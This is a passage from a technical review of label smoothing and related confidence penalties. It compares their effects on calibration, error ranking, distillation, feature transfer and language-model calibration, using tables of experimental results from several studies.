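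| Helena | 2.5651 → 2.5618 | 2.5504 → 2.5503 | 1.36 → 2.19 | 1.32 → 1.33 |
| Jannis | 0.7125 → 0.7115 | 0.7168 → 0.7160 | 1.51 → 0.93 | 1.37 → 2.12 |
| Covertype | 0.2516 → 0.2478 | 0.2771 → 0.2589 | 1.14 → 1.27 | 3.23 → 1.19 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.8127 → 0.7311 | 0.6405 → 0.6361 | 5.72 → 2.08 | 2.32 → 2.67 |

The WideResNet on CIFAR-10 is the clearest example of Wang, Feng and Zhang's point. Label smoothing gave a lower log loss than one-hot labels before temperature scaling. Scaling then cut the log loss by 20% with one-hot labels but by only 0.3% with smoothed ones, which left the one-hot model with the lower loss. The same reversal occurred with a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, where the log loss fell from 0.8785 to 0.8070 with one-hot labels and from 0.8388 to 0.8374 with smoothed ones.

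After correction, one-hot training had the lower log loss on all five image tasks, and on Jannis and Covertype. It also had the lower ECE on most of the eleven tasks. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of a smoothed network in several cases, which can happen because it minimises log loss rather than ECE.

One exception is 20 Newsgroups, where label smoothing raised accuracy from 76.9% to 83.2%, which temperature scaling cannot do. The smoothed network also had a much lower log loss, even after both networks were corrected, so the practitioner there is choosing between two classifiers of different quality.

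Label smoothing also does better on the Brier score than on log loss. Before temperature scaling, the smoothed networks matched or beat the one-hot networks' Brier scores in all eleven cases. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, smoothing improved the Brier score from 0.0953 to 0.0872 but made the log loss worse. This is partly because log loss penalises the remaining uncertainty in a correct prediction more heavily. A correct prediction with probability 0.91, the smoothed target for ten classes at ε = 0.1, has a log loss of 0.094 but a Brier score of only 0.009.

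Horowitz and Gal tried only two strengths of label smoothing, 0.05 and 0.1, so better tuning might narrow some of the gaps. They did not test the confidence penalty, and their results may not apply to it because its probabilities behave differently from those of label smoothing, as the earlier table shows. The same comparison is missing for belief matching.

### Penalties that act more selectively

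One reply to the bias argument is to penalise only excessive confidence. In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues proposed a loss that leaves a logit alone until it falls too far below the largest one:

−ln p_y + λ Σₖ max(0, z_max − zₖ − m)

Here z_max is the largest logit, m is the margin and λ is the weight of the penalty. With ten classes, a margin of 6 and the other nine classes equally likely, the penalty applies only when the top probability exceeds 0.978. An input whose true top probability is 0.9 has a logit gap of 4.39, which is within the margin, so the penalty does not bias its optimal prediction. At a true probability of 0.99 the gap is 6.79, which exceeds the margin, so the penalty introduces some bias.

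In Horowitz and Gal's experiments, this margin-based smoothing had a lower ECE than one-hot training in all eleven cases before correction, while ordinary label smoothing did in only eight. The table shows how much of the advantage remained in the log loss after temperature scaling, and the results of Horowitz and Gal's own method.

| Data (network) | One-hot labels | Margin-based smoothing | Neighbourhood smoothing |
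|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50) | 0.1863 | 0.2206 | 0.1698 |
| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | 0.1575 | 0.1710 | 0.1566 |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) | 0.8489 | 0.8558 | 0.7944 |
| CIFAR-100 (WideResNet) | 0.8070 | 0.8173 | 0.7613 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.4415 | 1.4208 | 1.4098 |
| Helena | 2.5618 | 2.5498 | 2.5497 |
| Jannis | 0.7115 | 0.7121 | 0.7042 |
| Covertype | 0.2478 | 0.2485 | 0.2449 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.7311 | 0.6320 | 0.7290 |

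The margin removes much of the theoretical bias, but margin-based smoothing still did worse than corrected one-hot training on all four CIFAR tasks. It did better on Tiny-ImageNet, Helena and 20 Newsgroups.

Another reply is to let the penalty depend on the input. Zhang and Sabuncu's Beta smoothing smooths labels more for images that are harder for the network to classify. Horowitz and Gal's neighbourhood smoothing instead trains the network to make similar predictions for similar inputs. After an initial period of ordinary training, it links each example to the ten others with the most similar hidden-layer activations. It then penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions for linked examples, which is the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their midpoint. This penalty does not favour low confidence, because two identical predictions have a divergence of zero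 however confident they are.

Suppose the network should be 80% confident about each of two neighbouring photographs, but is 95% confident about one and 75% about the other. Averaging gives 85% for both, and the sum of squared errors drops from 0.025 to 0.005. If the network is 95% confident about both, averaging changes nothing, but temperature scaling can correct the shared error, so the two methods can complement each other. Averaging does harm when the neighbours should have very different confidences. Horowitz and Gal proved that, when both neighbours have the same predicted class, averaging helps only if the squared difference between their true probabilities of being correct is smaller than the expected squared difference between their errors.

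The results fit this account. Neighbourhood smoothing had a lower log loss than one-hot training in all eleven cases, both before and after temperature scaling. After scaling, it had the lowest log loss of the eight methods on seven of the eight image and tabular tasks. The gains were much smaller on text, and both kinds of label smoothing beat neighbourhood smoothing on 20 Newsgroups. Linking examples at random gave worse results than linking true neighbours in all three comparisons, so smoothing in general does not explain the gains.

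The size of the advantage is less certain, because the search for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 covered 30 combinations of starting time and strength for neighbourhood smoothing but only two strengths for label smoothing. Still, the method shows that a penalty during training can improve the predictions relative to each other, which temperature scaling does not do. Much of the initial ECE advantage of confidence-lowering methods disappears once every network has its own temperature. On the CIFAR tasks, the spread in ECE between the eight methods was 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before temperature scaling and 0.5 to 1.1 after.

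### Dirichlet calibration is not a Dirichlet prior

A more flexible correction might help the smoothed networks. Meelis Kull and colleagues proposed one in 2019, called Dirichlet calibration. Like temperature scaling, it is applied after training, and despite its name it places no prior on the class probabilities.

The Dirichlet distribution here describes the outputs of a trained network. Take all the held-out photographs of cats, and suppose the network's prediction vectors for them follow a Dirichlet distribution. Suppose the vectors for dogs and foxes follow two others. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of class j after seeing the output p:

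P(j | p) ∝ πⱼ × (1/B(αⱼ)) × Πₖ pₖ^(αⱼₖ − 1)

πⱼ is the share of class j in the data, and αⱼ is the set of concentration parameters for that class. The logarithm of this expression is linear in the logarithms of the original probabilities, so the correction has the form

p′ = softmax(W ln p + v)

where W is a K × K matrix and v is a list of K numbers. Temperature scaling is the special case in which W has 1/T along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and v is zero. The general version can also correct errors that affect particular classes. If the animal classifier consistently underestimates foxes, adding ln 2 to the fox entry of v changes (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.610, 0.225, 0.165).

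This flexibility requires many parameters, 110 for ten classes and 10,100 for a hundred. Horowitz and Gal had only 5,000 held-out images for CIFAR-100, so they used a version of the correction that penalises v and the off-diagonal entries of W.

Dirichlet calibration repaired more of the damage from label smoothing than temperature scaling did. On Covertype, the smoothed network's log loss was 0.2589 after temperature scaling and 0.2483 after Dirichlet calibration, close to the 0.2478 of the one-hot network with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, the smoothed network's log loss was 0.2191 after temperature scaling and 0.2108 after Dirichlet calibration, still well above the one-hot network's 0.1863. These figures are slightly optimistic because Horowitz and Gal used the test results to pick the best of five corrections. They suggest that smoothed networks do worse partly because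 a single temperature is the wrong correction, but that better corrections still leave a gap on some data sets.

### Ranking inputs by uncertainty

Users often want to know a network's uncertainty so they can decide which answers to trust. This use depends on how the uncertainty ranks the inputs, and a well-calibrated network can still rank them poorly. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (November 2026) tested this use in *probly*, a software package and benchmark. They fixed label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and also included label relaxation, whose loss is zero when the wrong classes together receive at most 0.1 of the probability.

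The benchmark has three tasks, and higher scores are better on all of them. In selective prediction, the network gives no answer on its most uncertain inputs, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over different shares of unanswered inputs. In out-of-distribution detection, the network's uncertainty is used to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In active learning, the network repeatedly selects the next examples for a person to label, and the score is its accuracy averaged over these rounds.

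| Task | One-hot labels | Label smoothing | Label relaxation | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction, ImageNet | 0.927 | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.914 |
| Selective prediction, CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| Detection, ImageNet | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.803 |
| Detection, CIFAR-10 | 0.912 | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.919 |
| Active learning, letters | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.744 | 0.946 |
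| Active learning, CIFAR-10 | 0.815 | 0.819 | 0.814 | 0.800 |

Label smoothing made selective prediction worse on both data sets, and on CIFAR-10 it badly damaged the detection of images very different from the training data. Temperature scaling improved detection and gave mixed results on selective prediction. It can affect these scores even though it never changes the predicted class, because it can change which of two predictions is more uncertain. For example, (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) has lower entropy than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but a temperature of T = 0.5 reverses the order.

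In active learning, label smoothing worked better than temperature scaling. Temperature scaling may have done poorly because it needs held-out labels, which are scarce in this setting.

Label smoothing does not always harm selective prediction. On a similar test with CIFAR-100, Horowitz and Gal's smoothed WideResNet had an average error of 0.053 across different shares of refused inputs, compared with 0.061 for the one-hot network. Hofman and colleagues tested only one smoothing strength. They ran each method three times for selective prediction and detection. For active learning, they ran each method ten times on letters and five times on CIFAR-10. Their package does not yet include the confidence penalty or Dirichlet calibration, so the benchmark cannot rank all the methods in the dispute.

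### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train the same network with one-hot labels, label smoothing, the confidence penalty and margin-based smoothing, tuning the strength of each penalty equally thoroughly. It would then compare every network uncorrected, with temperature scaling and with Dirichlet calibration. It would need to report accuracy, log loss, the Brier score and ECE, because these metrics rank the methods differently in existing results.

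Each method should also have the same total number of labels. Horowitz and Gal held out the same examples for every method, which is fair if the practitioner has to choose ε anyway. Someone who uses a default ε could also train on those examples, which may matter when labels are scarce. Tuning label smoothing also takes more compute, because trying five strengths means training five networks, while fitting a temperature takes one trained network and a search over a single number.

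Varying the size of the training set would be most informative. If label smoothing mainly cancels overfitting, its calibration advantage over uncorrected one-hot training should shrink as the data grow and eventually reverse, with the smoothed network's ECE approaching ε(accuracy − 1/K). If it also helps the network learn better features, some of its advantage in accuracy or log loss should remain after the best available correction. Images labelled by many people, such as those in CIFAR-10H, could be used to check directly whether the corrected probabilities match human disagreement. Tests on blurred or noisy images would show whether a temperature fitted on clean data still helps.

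## What is lost when confidence is penalised

Label smoothing can make a classifier more accurate and better calibrated, but it can also make the classifier's confidence a poorer guide to which of its answers are wrong. It can also reduce the information in the hidden layers that other tasks could use. The experiments that show these harms are more convincing than the published explanations, but the experiments mostly leave out the confidence penalty and Dirichlet-based losses.

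### Calibration without ranking

Suppose the animal classifier gets 98% of 500 clear photographs right and 62% of 500 blurred ones, for an overall accuracy of 80%. The table shows four ways it might report its confidence. The ECE uses bands of width 0.1.

| Version | Confidence, clear | Confidence, blurred | ECE | Error rate in the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0 | 2% |
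| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 20% (random half) |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2% |
| D | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 38% |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only A separates easy photographs from hard ones. C is badly underconfident but ranks the photographs as well as A does. D ranks them backwards but still has a very low ECE, because both of its confidence values fall in the same band, where the errors cancel.

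Ranking matters in selective classification, where a model declines the cases it is least confident about, for example by passing them to a person. The share of cases it answers is its coverage, and the error rate on those cases is its selective risk. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, version C answers only the clear photographs, so its coverage is 50% and its risk is 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes it answer everything and raises its risk to 20%.

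The user normally picks the threshold on held-out labels to meet a target risk. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives an equivalent form of this target. Each accepted error adds one minus the target, each accepted correct answer subtracts the target, and the expected total must not exceed zero. With a target of 1%, 99 accepted correct answers balance one accepted error. Raising the threshold can increase the risk, as in version D, where going from 0.80 to 0.82 increases it from 20% to 38%.

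### Smoothing and the most confident errors

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their main measure is the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. They also report the share of wrong answers accepted when the confidence threshold accepts 95% of the correct ones. The table gives both measures for CIFAR-10, in percent.

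| Network | ROC area, one-hot | ROC area, smoothed | Errors accepted, one-hot | Errors accepted, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 45.0 | 44.8 |
| WideResNet | 93.2 | 85.3 | 32.9 | 34.2 |
| DenseNet | 92.9 | 84.5 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 86.0 | 42.3 | 41.0 |

Smoothing lowered the ROC area by six to nine points but hardly changed the number of errors accepted at the loose threshold, so the harm must be mostly among the more confident predictions. Users who need a very low error rate will notice it, but those who reject only a few cases may not.

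Other methods did less harm. For ResNet-110, the ROC area was 86.9% with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and 90.7% with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that popular calibration methods also made failure prediction worse on ImageNet. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) partly disagrees, arguing that the right calibration technique can help detect errors in certain tasks. The harm from smoothing also varies with the data. Zhu and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 it lowered the ROC area of ResNet-110 only from 85.0% to 82.9%.

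Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, ran the most controlled test. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, all from scratch with simple recipes, varying only the smoothing strength ε. Smoothing often reduced the error rate at full coverage, but as coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse than those trained on one-hot labels, and stronger smoothing did more damage. When errors on ImageNet were limited to 1%, the smoothed networks could answer almost nothing. In one street scene, a smoothed network and a one-hot network mistook part of a pavement for road, but the smoothed network was much more confident in its mistake.

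Xia and colleagues also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not trained on. The table shows the error rates among the most confident 10% of predictions on this mixture.

| ε | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | ResNet-50, all | Transformer, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
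| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% | 6.0% |

The error rate rises overall partly because the smoothed networks accept more sketches, which are harder, but it also rises within each kind of image. Smaller experiments on film reviews and CIFAR-100 gave similar results. On two tables of customer data the effect was weaker, and Xia and colleagues caution that there were too few errors to measure it precisely.

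Many published image classifiers use label smoothing by default. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why earlier surveys found some very accurate models surprisingly poor at selective classification.

### The logit-gradient argument

Xia and colleagues explain the damage by comparing the slopes of the two losses. Let ηₖ be the true probability of class k for an input. The slopes with respect to logit k are

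Cross-entropy: pₖ − ηₖ

Label smoothing: pₖ − (1 − ε)ηₖ − ε/K

Label smoothing therefore adds ε(ηₖ − 1/K) to the slope. For the top logit, ηₖ is the probability that the answer is right, so smoothing lowers this logit more when the answer is more likely to be right.

Suppose the animal classifier gives two photographs a cat probability of 0.9, and the true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.40. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 adds 0.062 and 0.007 to the slopes for the cat logit, so it holds back the more accurate prediction about nine times as strongly. With a one-hot label for each photograph, smoothing adds 0.067 to the top logit's slope if the answer is right and subtracts 0.033 if it is wrong.

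A network that fitted the data perfectly would keep its ranking, because (1 − ε)η + ε/K rises with η. The argument therefore holds only if the network fits some inputs better than others. Xia and colleagues found the pattern they expected. Among test predictions with the same top probability, the smoothed ResNet-50 had higher top logits on wrong answers than on right ones, while the one-hot network showed little difference.

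However, the imbalance depends on the scale of the loss. Dividing the label-smoothing loss by 1 − ε gives cross-entropy plus b KL(u‖p), and the slope of that penalty is the same for right and wrong answers with equal confidence. The division changes only the effective learning rate and the relative strength of weight decay. At ε = 0.1, the imbalance amounts to a 10% smaller gradient from the label term, which seems too little to explain almost three times as many accepted errors.

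The finite target of label smoothing may matter more, although this is an inference that Xia and colleagues did not test. One-hot training keeps raising the network's confidence on examples it fits easily, which puts it above the confidence on harder ones. Smoothing gives every example the same finite target, so confidence on the easy examples stops rising there and confidence on the harder ones can reach the same level. This would also explain why the damage is worst among the most confident predictions.

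### Logit normalisation

The proposed repair leaves the trained network unchanged and replaces its top probability with another score. Luís Felipe Cattelan and Danilo Silva introduced this score in 2024. It subtracts the mean logit z̄ from every logit and divides the largest result by a measure of their overall size:

score = (z_max − z̄) / (Σₖ |zₖ − z̄|^r)^(1/r)

Xia and colleagues chose r from the whole numbers 1 to 8 on held-out data. For one smoothed ResNet-50 the best value was 5.

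Suppose one prediction over ten classes has logits of 6 and 4 for its top two classes, a second has 9 and 7, and all the other logits are zero. The top probabilities are 0.866 and 0.880, so softmax ranks the second prediction slightly higher. With r = 5, the normalised scores are 0.985 and 0.962, which reverses the order. This reversal helps a smoothed network because, among predictions with equal softmax confidence, the wrong ones tend to have higher top logits.

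The mathematical support for this is incomplete. Xia and colleagues proved that adding a constant to a set of positive logits lowers the score, but subtracting the mean cancels any such constant. Their explanation therefore also relies on the observation that the few largest logits vary much more than the rest.

In their experiments, normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the one-hot networks at low coverage, while preserving any accuracy advantage the smoothed networks had at full coverage. It made little difference to the one-hot networks. It failed on part of one street scene, where confidence stayed high for a large group of wrongly labelled pixels. The normalised score is not a probability, so users who also need calibrated probabilities have to produce them separately.

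### Tighter clusters and worse teachers

The second kind of damage occurs inside the network. The last layer has a weight vector for each class, which Müller and colleagues call a template, and each logit roughly measures how close the hidden activations are to that class's template. Smoothing gives all wrong classes the same target, so the activations for an image should be equally far from all the wrong templates. This draws the activations for each class into a tight cluster.

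Müller and colleagues projected the activations onto a plane through the templates of three classes to make the clusters visible. In one example, the classes were two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. With one-hot labels, the projected activations varied continuously between the poodles and the tench, so they showed how much each poodle resembled the fish. Label smoothing removed nearly all of this variation.

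They also estimated how much information the difference between two logits gives about which of 600 training images produced it. The maximum is ln 600, or 6.40. If the difference shows only which of two classes the image belongs to, the value is ln 2, or 0.69. Late in training, the estimate for the smoothed network was only slightly above 0.69.

This information is useful in distillation, which works like self-distillation except that the student is usually smaller than its teacher. On the MNIST digits, a teacher trained on one-hot labels with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, students of smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained directly on smoothed labels. All the students of a one-hot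 teacher did better than those trained directly on smoothed labels.

In 2021 Zhiqiang Shen and co-authors argued the opposite. They agreed that smoothing erases some information, but found that it also moves similar classes further apart, which makes them easier for a student to learn. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, tried to reconcile the two results by varying the distillation temperature T. Raising T flattens the teacher's predictions. The table shows student accuracy in percent, first with a teacher trained on one-hot labels and then with one trained on smoothed labels (ε = 0.1).

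| Student and data | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 71.5 / 71.6 | 71.3 / 68.4 | 69.6 / 66.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.5 / 77.0 | 76.2 / 76.1 | 75.4 / 75.8 |
| ResNet-18, birds | 80.2 / 80.9 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 80.8 / 78.2 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 82.9 / 83.7 | 82.5 / 83.4 | 82.1 / 82.1 |
| MobileNetV2, birds | 81.1 / 81.7 | 81.9 / 80.6 | 81.3 / 79.0 |

At temperature T = 1, every student did better with the smoothed teacher, but higher temperatures badly hurt the smaller students trained with it. Chandrasegaran and colleagues explain that a smoothed teacher still gives similar classes slightly more probability than unrelated ones. Raising T increases the probabilities of the similar classes, so the student's clusters for those classes move closer together and lose the extra separation that smoothing had created.

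This explanation fits Müller and colleagues' MNIST result, because their student matched the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. It does not fit their CIFAR-10 result, where smoothed teachers produced worse students even at T = 1, so a low temperature does not always solve the problem. Smoothed teachers are not always worse, however. When each teacher in the table uses its best temperature, the smoothed one does better in four of the five rows, mostly by less than a percentage point.

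### MaxSup

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, trace both kinds of damage to what smoothing does when the network is wrong. They write the label-smoothing loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the correct logit z_y:

−ln p_y + ε(z_y − z̄)

The penalty is ε/K times the sum of the differences between z_y and every other logit. Zhou and colleagues split this sum in two. Logits below z_y contribute positive terms, which limit confidence in the correct class. Logits above z_y exist only when the prediction is wrong. They contribute negative terms, so the penalty falls as the wrong logits move further above the correct one. Zhou and colleagues call this second part error amplification.

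Their remedy, Max Suppression or MaxSup, applies the penalty to the largest logit, whichever class it belongs to:

−ln p_y + ε(z_max − z̄)

The table gives the penalties for the animal classifier's logits (2, 1, 0) with ε = 0.1.

| True class | Terms below z_y | Terms above z_y | Smoothing penalty | MaxSup penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Dog | 0.033 | −0.033 | 0 | 0.100 |
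| Fox | 0 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 0.100 |

"Error amplification" is too strong a name, because cross-entropy outweighs the negative terms. If the animal is a fox, the slope for the fox logit is −0.910 with cross-entropy alone, −0.843 with smoothing and −0.943 with MaxSup. Gradient descent raises the fox logit under all three losses, so smoothing only slows the correction. Even that slowdown depends on the scale of the loss, since dividing the smoothing loss by 1 − ε changes its slope to −0.937, which is steeper than with cross-entropy alone. At any scale, MaxSup gives mistakes more weight relative to correct predictions than smoothing does. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, the smoothing and MaxSup losses are identical.

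Zhou and colleagues tested the parts separately with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. Accuracy was 74.21% with one-hot labels, 75.91% with smoothing, 75.98% with only the terms below z_y and 73.63% with only the terms above it. MaxSup reached 76.12%. The terms above z_y clearly do harm by themselves, but removing them from label smoothing gained only 0.07 points, less than the normal variation between runs. The main comparison, in which the penalty strength increased during training, gave MaxSup a more consistent advantage:

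| Network | One-hot | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.09 | 69.54 | 69.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.41 | 76.91 | 77.69 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.96 | 77.37 | 78.18 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.40 | 71.61 | 72.08 |
| DeiT-Small | 74.39 | 76.08 | 76.49 |

These experiments do not include selective classification, so they leave open whether MaxSup also repairs the ranking of right and wrong answers.

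### Transfer to other tasks

Practitioners often reuse a trained network's hidden features for a new task. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) builds on an earlier finding that label smoothing and dropout make these features transfer less well. Zhou and colleagues tested this again by freezing a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitting a linear classifier to its features. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the new data.

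| New data | One-hot | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 90.1 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| Birds | 70.2 | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| Flowers | 91.0 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Food | 72.4 | 67.8 | 70.9 |
| Pets | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.9 |

Smoothing reduced accuracy on all six data sets, by as much as six points. MaxSup recovered between half and two thirds of the lost accuracy on the first five and beat one-hot training on the last. The size of the drop depends on how carefully the experimenter fits the new classifier. A narrower search over its settings gave 81.4%, 74.6% and 81.0% on CIFAR-10, which makes smoothing look much worse than it does in the table.

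Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to variation within each class. On validation images, label smoothing reduced this variation from 0.331 to 0.254, while MaxSup reduced it to 0.300. But variation alone is not a reliable guide to useful features, because a penalty on the size of all the logits kept more of it than either (0.314) and had the worst transfer accuracy in the narrower CIFAR-10 test, at 72.4%.

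The disadvantage also disappeared when training on the new task could change the whole network. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-Small to label the pixels of everyday scenes, the overlap with the correct regions was 42.1% for the one-hot network, 42.4% for the smoothed one and 42.8% for MaxSup.

Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022) found mixed results with label smoothing in *Preserving Fine-Grain Feature Information in Classification via Entropic Regularization*. They trained networks to judge whether a face was older or younger than 36, then used a hidden feature to estimate the exact age. Smoothing gave worse estimates than one-hot labels. But when a network learned new classes from one image each, smoothing was slightly better, at 65.8% against 64.3% on small photographs and 59.9% against 59.6% on birds. Smoothing also seemed far better at estimating the mix of materials in each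 pixel of an aerial image, but the reported uncertainty was larger than the average errors.

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) argues from the MAP derivation that smoothing can teach a network more diverse features. The transfer results above show that it does not always do so.

### Whether other penalties share these harms

These experiments provide little direct evidence on the confidence penalty. Zhou and colleagues tested only its effect on ImageNet accuracy, where a ResNet-50 with c = 0.1 scored 76.58%, between one-hot training and label smoothing. Baena and colleagues left it out because they considered it similar to label smoothing, and Xia and colleagues did not include it. The claims below are therefore inferred from the losses.

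The confidence penalty should damage the internal clusters similarly if training continues long enough. On a memorised training set, the prediction that minimises the penalised loss depends only on the label, so it contains no information about which other classes an image resembles. Kudo's compression theorem relies on the same property. But the penalty acts weakly on very confident predictions and very unlikely classes, so it may erase this information more slowly.

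The confidence penalty could harm ranking more than label smoothing does. With unlimited data, label smoothing keeps inputs in order of their true top probability, but the confidence penalty does not, because its effect also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. With ten classes and c = 0.24, which matches ε = 0.1, consider two inputs. In the first, the top class has a true probability of 0.70 and one other class has the remaining 0.30, and the penalised loss is lowest when the network gives the top class 0.63. In the second, the top class has a true probability of 0.75 and the other nine share the rest equally, and the loss is lowest when the network gives the top class 0.60. A selective classifier would reject the second input first, although the network is more likely to be right about it.

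Belief matching should behave more like label smoothing. With unlimited data, the mean of its Dirichlet equals the smoothed class probabilities, which preserves the ranking of the classes. On a memorised training set, every image of a class gets the same Dirichlet, including the same α₀, which again removes any information about resemblances.

A Dirichlet prior with α slightly below 1 corresponds to negative label smoothing, which reverses the sign of the slope that Xia and colleagues blame for the damage. If their explanation is right, this prior should improve the ranking. They tried to test this but could not make training stable enough.

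## Smoothing and confidence in language models

The classes of a language model are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. In most tests, label smoothing has made fine-tuned language models better calibrated with little effect on accuracy. But most of these tests measure a model's confidence when it chooses among a few listed answers, and there is much less evidence about answers that a model writes freely. The confidence penalty has had mixed results, and a 2026 experiment improved accuracy by rewarding confidence instead.

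### A uniform prior over 128,000 tokens

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. With ε = 0.1, label smoothing gives the correct token a target of 0.9 and each wrong token about 8 in 10 million. The fitted logit gap is ln 1,152,001 = 13.96, compared with 4.51 for ten classes. The corresponding Dirichlet prior has α = 1.0000009.

This prior treats all tokens alike, although most are impossible in any given context. If 20 tokens could plausibly come next, the other 127,980 receive 99.98% of the probability that smoothing spreads across the vocabulary. A model that fitted these targets exactly would sample an impossible token about one time in ten, and would generate 100 tokens with no impossible ones only about once in 38,000 attempts. Many programs sample only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. A total of 0.95 would still admit about half of the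 impossible tokens, so the total would have to be below 0.9 to exclude them all.

Real models do not fit their targets this closely, especially after a short fine-tuning run. Still, the calculation strengthens Meister and colleagues' objection that smoothing stops a model from ruling words out. The total probability of all the impossible tokens matters more than the tiny probability of each one.

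A better prior would depend on the context, as the n-gram penalties of Malagutti and colleagues do. The right distribution is known for a few tasks. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to draw random samples from mathematical distributions, using soft token targets computed from each distribution. The gains carried over to other random-generation tasks, but some models became worse at arithmetic. Ordinary text doesn't provide such targets because it contains only one continuation of each passage.

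### Token confidence and answer confidence

A next-token probability measures how likely a token is to come next in a text, not how likely the text is to be true. A model asked for the capital of Australia might begin with "Canberra", "The" or "It", each with a probability of one third, even if all three openings lead to the right answer. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) likewise distinguishes a model's distribution over its vocabulary from the probabilities that particular continuations are valid.

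The two kinds of confidence are closer in multiple-choice questions, because one token, such as "B", can be the whole answer. Researchers often keep only the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to sum to one, which removes almost all of the direct effect of label smoothing. A model that fits the smoothed target gives "B" a probability of 0.9 and each other letter about 8 in 10 million, so its rescaled confidence in "B" is 0.999997. Any improvement in calibration must therefore come from how smoothing changes training as a whole.

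Easy tokens may be the cause. When a model already gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit is −0.01 with one-hot labels and +0.09 with smoothing, so smoothing pushes the logit down. Because all predictions share the last layer, this could also shrink the logits of the option letters. This explanation is inferred from the losses, and the experiments below do not test it.

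### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

Jerry Huang, Peng Lu and Qiuhao Zeng studied smoothing at this scale in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They first compared open base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers train further on example requests and responses. On MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, the instruction-tuned versions were visibly more overconfident.

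They then fine-tuned three base models on three instruction data sets. They tried smoothing strengths from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, and their main results use 0.1. The table shows accuracy and ECE on MMLU, where confidence means the probability of an answer among the listed options.

| Training data | Model | Accuracy, one-hot | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, one-hot | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
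| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 0.579 | 0.590 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral 7B | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3 8B | 0.651 | 0.646 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Tulu 3 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.533 | 0.531 | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 0.654 | 0.646 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
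| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 0.541 | 0.542 | 0.353 | 0.016 |

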